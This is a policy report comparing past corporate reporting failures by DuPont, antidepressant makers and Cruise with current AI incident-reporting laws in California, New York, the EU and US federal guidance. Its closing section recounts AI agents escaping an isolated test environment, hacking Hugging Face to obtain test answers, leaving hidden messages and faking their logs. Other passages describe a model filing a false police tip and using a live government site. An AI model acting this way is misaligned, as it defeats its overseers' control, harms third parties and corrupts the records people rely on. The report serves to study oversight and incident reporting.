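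DuPont settled in December 2005. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*, it agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on research and school science projects, but did not admit guilt or liability. Seven of the eight alleged violations concerned section 8(e), and the eighth was the incomplete answer of 1997.

The penalty was the largest that EPA had ever obtained without going to court, but it was a small fraction of the theoretical maximum. Granta Nakayama, then EPA's head of enforcement, explained why in a memo asking the agency's appeals board to approve the settlement. Nakayama (2005), in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure*, calculated what EPA could have won for the 1981 blood data alone if the case had gone to a hearing:

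| If the judge had decided that... | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| DuPont owed the full daily penalty for all of the nearly 20 years | $183.8 million |
| DuPont owed it only for the five years before the complaint | $16.6 million |
| The omission hadn't directly disrupted EPA's work, so a thirtieth of the daily rate applied | $6.1 million |

If DuPont had won both arguments, the maximum penalty would have been about $550,000. It might have owed nothing, because it could argue that EPA had to bring the case within five years of the original failure to report. EPA expected to win these points, but no judge had ever awarded the full daily penalty under section 8(e).

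DuPont's main argument on the substance was that the blood data only confirmed what EPA already knew, since the company had submitted similar results from animals. EPA replied that it had never had human data showing PFOA moving from mother to fetus. Prosecutors made similar arguments in the *Brady* cases, but DuPont's argument is weaker, because a regulator with animal data wants confirmation in humans, and because DuPont had thought the matter serious enough to investigate in its own workforce.

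EPA's amnesty programme weakened its case against DuPont over drinking water. DuPont had joined the programme and claimed that the agreements it signed between 1991 and 1996 had waived penalties for failing to report contamination. The judge found the documents so confusing that she couldn't tell what they had waived, and EPA agreed to limit the penalty for that count to the years before the 1996 settlement. An amnesty gets companies to disclose old findings, but if its terms are vague, it can also shield them from penalties for findings they withhold.

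EPA later required DuPont to provide clean drinking water or treatment to homes above a certain level of PFOA. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* records that the level was 150 parts per billion in 2002 and 0.5 in 2006, as the science developed. DuPont's internal guideline had been 1 part per billion, so for those four years the official threshold for action was 150 times the company's own. Better science accounts for much of the later change, so DuPont's silence can't be blamed for the whole gap, but the people setting the threshold needed evidence like DuPont's findings.

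Nakayama thought the case had made other companies more careful. Since July 2004, EPA had received noticeably more substantial-risk reports, along with more information that companies volunteered. The effect on DuPont itself is less clear. In December 2010 it agreed to pay EPA another $3.3 million for failing to report possible health risks, as the Center for Public Integrity pointed out at the time.

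### Medicines: the missing antidepressant trials

Drug makers face stricter rules than chemical makers in one important respect. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must send its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). When it applies to sell the drug, it must submit the results of its trials, good and bad. The FDA therefore knows which trials took place, what each was supposed to measure and how it turned out. Doctors used to see much less, because they relied on medical journals and companies had no duty to publish the results.

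*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008) measured how journal articles about drug trials differed from the FDA's reviews of the same trials. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the FDA, and his colleagues collected the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants it had approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers then looked for a journal article about each trial and compared its main result with the FDA's verdict.

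| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

In the published articles, 48 of the 51 trials (94%) appeared to have worked. The FDA considered 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive.

The 11 recast trials involved a subtler kind of selection than the 22 missing ones. Before a trial begins, researchers choose a primary outcome, the single measurement on which the drug will succeed or fail. They choose it in advance because a trial can measure many things, and some will look good by chance. With ten independent measurements and the usual 5% significance threshold, a useless drug has a 40% chance of passing at least one. In all 11 trials the drug had failed on the primary outcome, and the article presented another, positive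 result as if it were the main one. Nine of the articles omitted the failed outcome, and two gave it less prominence.

The published trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did. On a standard scale of the difference between drug and placebo, the average effect was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers combined all of its trials. But the missing results would have mattered to a doctor deciding whether a modest benefit justified the side effects.

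Turner and colleagues couldn't tell who was responsible for each gap, though the effect on readers was the same. Companies or researchers may have chosen not to submit disappointing trials, and journals may have rejected some that were submitted. The study was possible only because the FDA, which is independent of the companies, held a complete set of results. The researchers found some of the FDA's reviews on its website, and others had become public through freedom of information requests.

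Congress and the journals had already begun to close this gap. A 1997 law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register that opened in 2000. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for concealing unfavourable trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children, and the company settled for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish new trials that had not been registered at the start. A 2007 federal law required companies and researchers to register most trials of drugs and medical devices, and to post the results of many of them, generally within a year of completion. A rule that took effect in January 2017 extended the results requirement to products the FDA had not approved.

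Researchers register a trial and its primary outcome before anyone knows the result, so readers can later see if the trial was never published or if the article reports a different outcome. The entry is like England's schedule of unused material, but it is public, and researchers write it before they have results they might want to hide.

Reporting has improved since then but is still incomplete. Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison in 2022 with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA considered 15 of the trials positive, and the companies had published all 15. Of the other 15, the companies had published seven with their disappointing results intact, presented two as positive and left six unpublished. In the first study, they had accurately reported only three of 36 such trials. The new laws probably contributed to the improvement, and the journals' rules and the embarrassment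 caused by the first study may have helped too.

Many researchers and companies still ignored the duty to post results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under the American law, and found that 41% had reported within the one-year deadline and 64% had reported at all. The FDA didn't send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021. But because the trials were on a public register, three university researchers could name each trial with missing results, which nobody could do for the studies in DuPont's files.

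### Cars: the Cruise crash

The reporting duty for automated vehicles has a much simpler trigger. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered more than 100 companies to report certain crashes on public roads. The order covers vehicles that drive themselves and ordinary cars with advanced driver assistance, if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Under the original rules, a company had one day to report a crash if, for example, someone died or went to hospital, an air bag inflated or the vehicle hit a pedestrian. It had to send an update after ten days. Operators of self-driving vehicles also had to report minor crashes every month.

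Whether a company must report a crash depends on observable facts, such as whether an air bag inflated. The company doesn't need to decide whether its system was to blame or whether the crash reveals a substantial risk. This should remove most of the judgement that allowed chemical companies to justify not reporting.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

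Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time, but its first two written reports didn't mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. In those meetings Cruise's representatives tried to play a video of the whole crash, which they planned to show without explaining it. Connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed.

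California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintained that Cruise had shown it only the first part of the video, up to the initial stop. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the full video and received it about ten days after the crash. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that Cruise's staff had set out to deceive anyone. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal with federal prosecutors that postponed prosecution. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and the California Public Utilities Commission $112,500. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that was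 spending well over a billion dollars a year. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped driverless operations across the country, and in December 2024 General Motors announced that it would no longer fund the robotaxi business.

The simple trigger worked, and NHTSA heard about the crash almost immediately. But someone at Cruise still had to write the description, which left out that the car had pulled over with a person underneath it. That part of the crash raised the most serious doubts about the software, because a human driver had caused the first collision but the automated system alone had made the car pull over.

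NHTSA has amended the order several times. The version that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. It also stopped requiring reports of minor self-driving crashes that caused less than about $1,000 of property damage, and of driver-assistance crashes in which the only serious consequence was that a vehicle needed towing. The extra time should produce better first reports when a company is still working out what happened. It wouldn't have helped in Cruise's case, because the company knew about the dragging within hours and left it out of the ten-day report as well.

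Another weakness of the order is that a company can report only the crashes it hears about. A company whose cars transmit data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so it can look more dangerous. Under the order, NHTSA also doesn't collect the number of miles driven, and it warns against using the reports to compare companies. In August 2025 it began investigating why Tesla had submitted many reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

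### How far the comparison with AI goes

Each of these companies had the information it left out. DuPont had the blood results, the drug makers had sent their failed trials to the FDA, and Cruise's staff had watched the video. A duty only to investigate would not have helped. In each case an outsider had to obtain a second, fuller record through a lawsuit, a freedom of information request or a demand from another regulator.

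The DuPont and Cruise cases are well known because the companies were caught, so, like the exonerations, they can't show how common omissions are. The antidepressant study can show this, at least for its 12 drugs, because it started with the regulator's list of trials and compared it with the published articles. To measure omissions by AI developers, researchers would need a similar list of tests, compiled either before the developers saw the results or by someone else.

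AI findings are also harder to judge. Toxicologists can count tumours in treated and untreated rats, a drug trial has a primary outcome, and a crash investigator can see whether an air bag inflated. Bommasani and colleagues note that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science. Two competent teams can test the same model for dangerous knowledge and disagree because one gave it better tools or spent longer trying to get around its safeguards. A developer can therefore usually find a respectable technical reason to discount a worrying result, as chemical companies did when they weighed one tumour study against several clean ones. EPA could tell those companies to treat a significant increase in tumours as reportable, but no AI regulator can yet name an equivalent result for most of the dangers that worry people.

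Some harmful events are easier to define. For example, a developer can recognise an AI agent's break-in to another company's computers as a failure without a theory of AI risk. The Cruise case suggests that developers would report such events if required to, but that regulators would also need the logs to check the developers' descriptions.

The other large difference is that developers can use a new model inside the company for months before they sell it. A drug maker has to go to the FDA before it gives a new drug to any volunteer, and NHTSA's order applies once a vehicle is on a public road. Section 8(e) is the closest precedent for internal use, since EPA expects companies to report serious toxic effects even in a chemical still in development. DuPont used PFOA mainly in its factory, and the chemical reached the neighbours through their water.

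DuPont's neighbours could eventually have their water and blood tested by someone other than the company, but outsiders have no comparable way to test an AI model that its developer has never released.

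## What must AI developers report, to whom and how fast?

Outsiders' knowledge of an unreleased model depends largely on what the law requires its developer to tell them. As of December 2026, California and the European Union have binding rules in force for frontier developers, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The US federal government has issued demands and advice but has no general law. Nearly all binding incident-reporting duties apply only after a model has contributed to serious harm, so they cover far less than a developer learns from its tests and logs.

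### California's four kinds of incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025). The Act covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

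Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident". The Act lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or copies them, and this "results in death or bodily injury". The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
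3. Loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if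 a human did it.

The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. If a thief copies the weights of a frontier model and nobody gets hurt, the theft isn't an incident of the first kind, even though the thief can now run the model without its safeguards. The Act's chapter on whistleblowers has a wider definition that also counts a theft that damages property. But that definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, and it doesn't change what the company has to report.

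Suppose an AI agent escapes from its test environment, breaks into another company's systems and causes $10 million of damage. Nobody is injured, so the third kind doesn't apply, and the damage is a hundredth of the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. One could argue that the second kind still covers smaller harm if the danger could have become catastrophic. The developer could reasonably reply that a risk of a billion-dollar loss hasn't materialised if the loss was $10 million.

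The fourth kind is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm, and its conditions are strict. The model must have deceived its own developer; deceiving a customer or openly ignoring a restriction doesn't count. The exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception makes sense, because developers would otherwise have to report each time such a test succeeded. Deception that turns up in a test of something else, such as coding ability, can still qualify. But the developer then has to decide whether the episode demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it may have no injury or damage to go by.

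### Deadlines and contents

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If a developer learns of an imminent danger that hasn't yet harmed anyone, the rule therefore applies only if the event is of the fourth kind.

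Both deadlines run from discovery, so they don't push a developer to look for incidents. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and the police heard about it in early October. Even if the tip had been a critical safety incident, the 15 days would have started only in late September, after most of the delay.

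The report itself can be very short. The state's reporting system must ask for four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model.

Under SB 53, a developer can submit a short statement without attaching logs, transcripts or test results, so it could easily leave something out, as Cruise did in its crash reports. Cruise had to send an update, but a developer that learns more after its first report under SB 53 can choose whether to amend it.

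Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the emergency office's page on the law, directs them to the same confidential portal that developers use. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Outsiders can therefore report an incident that the developer decided not to report, if they hear about it.

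The office can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the public can't obtain them through a records request. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If it has reviewed only one or two, it may struggle to say much about them without identifying the companies involved.

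### Reports that don't wait for an incident

Every three months, large frontier developers must also send the emergency office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from models they use inside the company. A developer can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer tells the office in writing.

Unlike the federal order on car crashes, this duty covers products that are not yet in public use. However, the company both conducts the assessment and writes the summary that the office receives.

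Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their published safety framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

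The Act requires summaries of the assessments rather than a list of every test, so the developer with 40 tests and 6 worrying results can comply without disclosing either number, provided its summary isn't misleading. If the developer never releases a model to third parties, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on that model. Letting outsiders use the model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as a release.

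Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify any redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, as with privileged documents in American lawsuits.

The ban on false statements may help when a developer leaves a result out of the document. A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer can't excuse a careless claim just by showing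 that it believed the claim.

A system card could break the ban even if every sentence in it was true. For example, it might report a test in which a model refused to help with a biological weapon, but leave out a second test in which the model helped. If the card didn't discuss biological weapons at all, the state would have a harder case under this ban, because it would first have to find a statement that the omission made misleading.

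A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a much smaller share. Unlike the American law on chemicals, the Act doesn't increase the penalty with each day of delay. It sets no civil penalty for smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents.

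California doesn't appear to have amended these terms since August 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November on how to put SB 53 into practice, calls the Act a first step and says California will need to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. The state adopted two further AI laws in September, but CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes them as rules for auditors. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer every year from January 2027. The annual review doesn't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

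### New York and Illinois

From January 2027, developers will have much less time to report critical safety incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026) explain in *AI Goes Off Script* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set a 72-hour deadline and define these incidents essentially as California does. The leading developers offer their models in all three states, so they will usually have to meet that deadline even though California allows 15 days.

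A short deadline gives the state an early warning, but the developer may not yet understand what happened. OpenAI and its outside investigators took weeks to work out how the company's agents had broken into another firm's systems in July 2026. The first report of an event like that will be incomplete, and its value will depend on what the developer adds later.

In New York, developers will report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office said the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer could know about an event for some time before determining that it meets the legal definition. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

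In June 2025, New York's legislature first passed a bill with a broader reporting trigger. It would have covered the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of safety controls, or a model acting autonomously without a user's request. Developers would have had to report such an event even if nobody was injured, as long as it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's. Sharing a definition makes compliance simpler, but it also means that all three states' laws leave out the same incidents.

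Illinois will go further than California by requiring annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal reporting channels and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of harm than the American state laws. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must track and document serious incidents. They must also report relevant information about the incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

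An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Europe's reporting duty may apply if a model's medical advice contributes to a single patient's death, whereas California's would normally require a loss of control or a much larger disaster. But the European definition of a serious incident doesn't include worrying test results or model escapes that do little damage. Fischer and Presta point out that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding.

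"Without undue delay" is vague, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets more exact deadlines. The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Signatories must send a first report within 2 days if a model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out. They have 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The deadline may be shorter for a cybersecurity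 breach than for a death because a breach is more likely to be continuing when the report arrives.

The Code also requires much more information than California does. Developers must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must describe the chain of events and the outputs that led to the harm, analyse the root cause and explain which safeguards failed. They should also include related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near-misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become incidents but didn't. The AI Office therefore receives near-miss data only as background to an incident that the developer already has to report.

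Signatories must also send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the European market. It covers the model's capabilities, the risks the developer identified, its tests and safeguards, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Code calls for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples won't reveal much about a test with thousands of questions, but random selection limits the developer's freedom to choose its examples, which few rules do. The developer still decides which evaluations are relevant. The full report is confidential, and developers publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

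Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used in medical devices or recruitment, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Providers normally have 15 days from becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They must also investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk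 systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so this duty has little practical effect so far. In recruitment, for example, it will apply to the provider of the recruitment software, which may not be the company that trained the underlying model.

The European and Californian rules share some gaps, according to a 2026 comparison by Gomez and colleagues, summarised in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Neither set of rules requires developers to report near-misses or provides a way to escalate an event because the harm would be irreversible. They also have no mechanism for adding up related incidents that individually fall below the reporting threshold, so if a hundred copies of an agent each do a little damage, the developer may not have to report any of it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*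 adds that European rules don't require an independent investigation after a developer reports an incident.

### What Washington has asked for

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. A September 2026 explainer by the news organisation CNA describes general laws that might still apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its products.

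These laws mostly protect investors, customers and people whose data leaks. The investor rule covers attacks that compromise a company's own systems or information, so if a developer's agent breaks into another firm, the victim is more likely than the developer to have something to disclose. CNA concluded that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to make it public if nobody has lost data or money.

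The White House took a harder line in October 2026. President Trump had just set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general). Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had submitted visa applications through a live State Department website instead of the practice copy it should have used. The task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays a report by Axios, describes this as a national security duty that companies can't decline, but reports no mention of how the government would check compliance or punish failures.

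The statement has no legal force of its own. A White House announcement can't impose a legal duty on private companies unless a law gives the government that power, and the reports of the statement don't identify such a law. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* also points out that the task force isn't a regulator. Clayton indicated on 17 October that mandatory reporting was still under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in February 2027. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing a process for companies to report incidents.

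Developers may obey anyway, because the federal government is an important customer and could ask Congress for stricter rules. But no legal text defines which events count or how long "immediately" is. Several leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Delo notes that it commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no reporting deadlines and doesn't require them to notify regulators.

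The administration may have since softened its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news page, reported in November that the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months for companies that volunteered information about critical incidents. The post relies on an unnamed official, so it is weak evidence of a change in policy.

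### Control incidents and near-misses

The most useful federal document is the voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published on 16 October by NIST, NSA and CISA, the agencies responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed to limit the task or preserve human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that didn't become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

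These definitions would cover much of what the state laws miss. The agent that escapes and causes $10 million of damage has clearly caused a control incident. Its escape would count even if it damaged nothing, because the definition doesn't require harm or an effect on anyone outside the company. If the agent found a way out but a monitor stopped it before it escaped, the developer could record a near-miss.

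The main exclusion is for outside interference. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident. This separates models that someone has hijacked from models that depart from their task unprompted, and the two need different remedies. The exclusion could be hard to apply, because a developer may need days of work on the logs to find out which happened. The word "significant" also leaves room for disagreement, and the agencies have left a common system for scoring severity to future work.

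According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance asks developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that weren't its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the people responding to the incident. Developers should meet any legal reporting duties, then voluntarily send information about incidents and near-misses to specialist AI centres at NIST and the NSA. Those reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions and why they happened, as well as listing the systems it broke into.

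A company can ignore the guidance without breaking the law, but the National Law Review expects the guidance to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, for example in contracts, insurance and lawsuits. It could also gain some legal force through California's SB 53, which lets the state's emergency office accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the incident reports it requires, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose that route and then failed to meet the federal standard would violate California's law. Guidance that leaves reporting to a company's discretion would be unlikely to qualify as equivalent.

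Congress could base a binding duty on definitions like these, but it hasn't. CNA describes a bill, which its sponsor called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", that would make companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Such behaviour would trigger a report even if it had caused no harm. Delo reports that two bills have stalled, one on AI incident reporting and one on overseeing the development of advanced models. Tam summarises other proposals, which would add independent audits, evaluations before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems.

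### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, any appropriate authority | No, apart from anonymised annual totals | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
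| California SB 53, internal use | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | No | Same |
| California SB 53, releases | New or substantially modified model | At or before release | The public | Yes, with redactions | Same |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Essentially the same as California's for incidents | 72 hours | State authorities; in New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services | New York's office issues annual reports | In New York, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
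| EU Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, Model Report | Model with systemic risk enters the market | By that date | AI Office | Summary where necessary | None for breaking the Code itself; fines under the Act |
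| EU Article 73, mostly postponed | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | National authorities | No | Set by member states |
| White House task force statement | Incident involving a developer's model | Immediately | Federal government and those affected | Not clearly defined | None named |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Control incident or near-miss | Voluntary | Those affected; AI centres at NIST and the NSA | Where required | None |

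The documents that call for reporting the widest range of events have the least legal force. Among the jurisdictions in the table, only Europe legally requires developers to report a near-miss, and only when it is connected to an incident they must report there.

### Other countries

Most countries have no frontier developer, but their citizens use those developers' models. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty such jurisdictions as they stood on 30 July 2026, counting the European Union as one. They recorded each provision on risk assessment, testing, prohibited uses and incident reporting, and noted where they had confirmed that a jurisdiction had none. Their paper is a working draft, so the figures may change.

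Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had rules or guidance in at least three of the four areas. Eleven had at least one provision in every area, and only five had more than one in each. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

Duties to report incidents have usually come from older laws on other subjects. Schwab and colleagues found that these duties fall on whoever the law already regulated, typically a business that uses or supplies an AI product. For example, a bank might have to tell its regulator that an AI system failed, while the company that trained the model has no duty to tell anyone. The regulator would learn what went wrong at the bank but not whether the developer had seen the same fault in its own tests. Some countries may go further. Among the countries in the study,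 Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers, and Brazil and Chile are ahead of several G7 members in preparing legislation.

China is outside the study because it has its own frontier developers. Delo reports that the Chinese government has broad powers over technology companies but divides AI oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Delo points out that both governments first need to get the information from their leading companies, which don't currently provide what the channel would require.

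## Did the AI incidents of 2026 have to be reported?

The incidents probably did not have to be reported, at least in California. The main test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI published an account of the break-in within days and a long technical report in August. A state official said the incident had not met the threshold for reporting under California's SB 53.

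OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. The other, which was responsible for most of the break-in, was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI meant to confine the agents to an isolated environment without internet access. The agents got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them, though no human had told them to attack the company.

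Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected to the test.

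### Applying California's four categories

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of a model's weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control, and deception of the developer. The theft and loss-of-control categories both require death or bodily injury. The break-in injured nobody, so it fits neither category, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense.

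Catastrophic harm fits a little better, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the harm to Hugging Face was far below the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the remaining category, deception, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They divided it into three conditions and found room for doubt about each.

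One requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like deception but could also be described as using every available means to solve the task. Public accounts in July didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation which found, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. If the agents did this to mislead OpenAI's staff or monitoring systems, the case for deception is much stronger than it was when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

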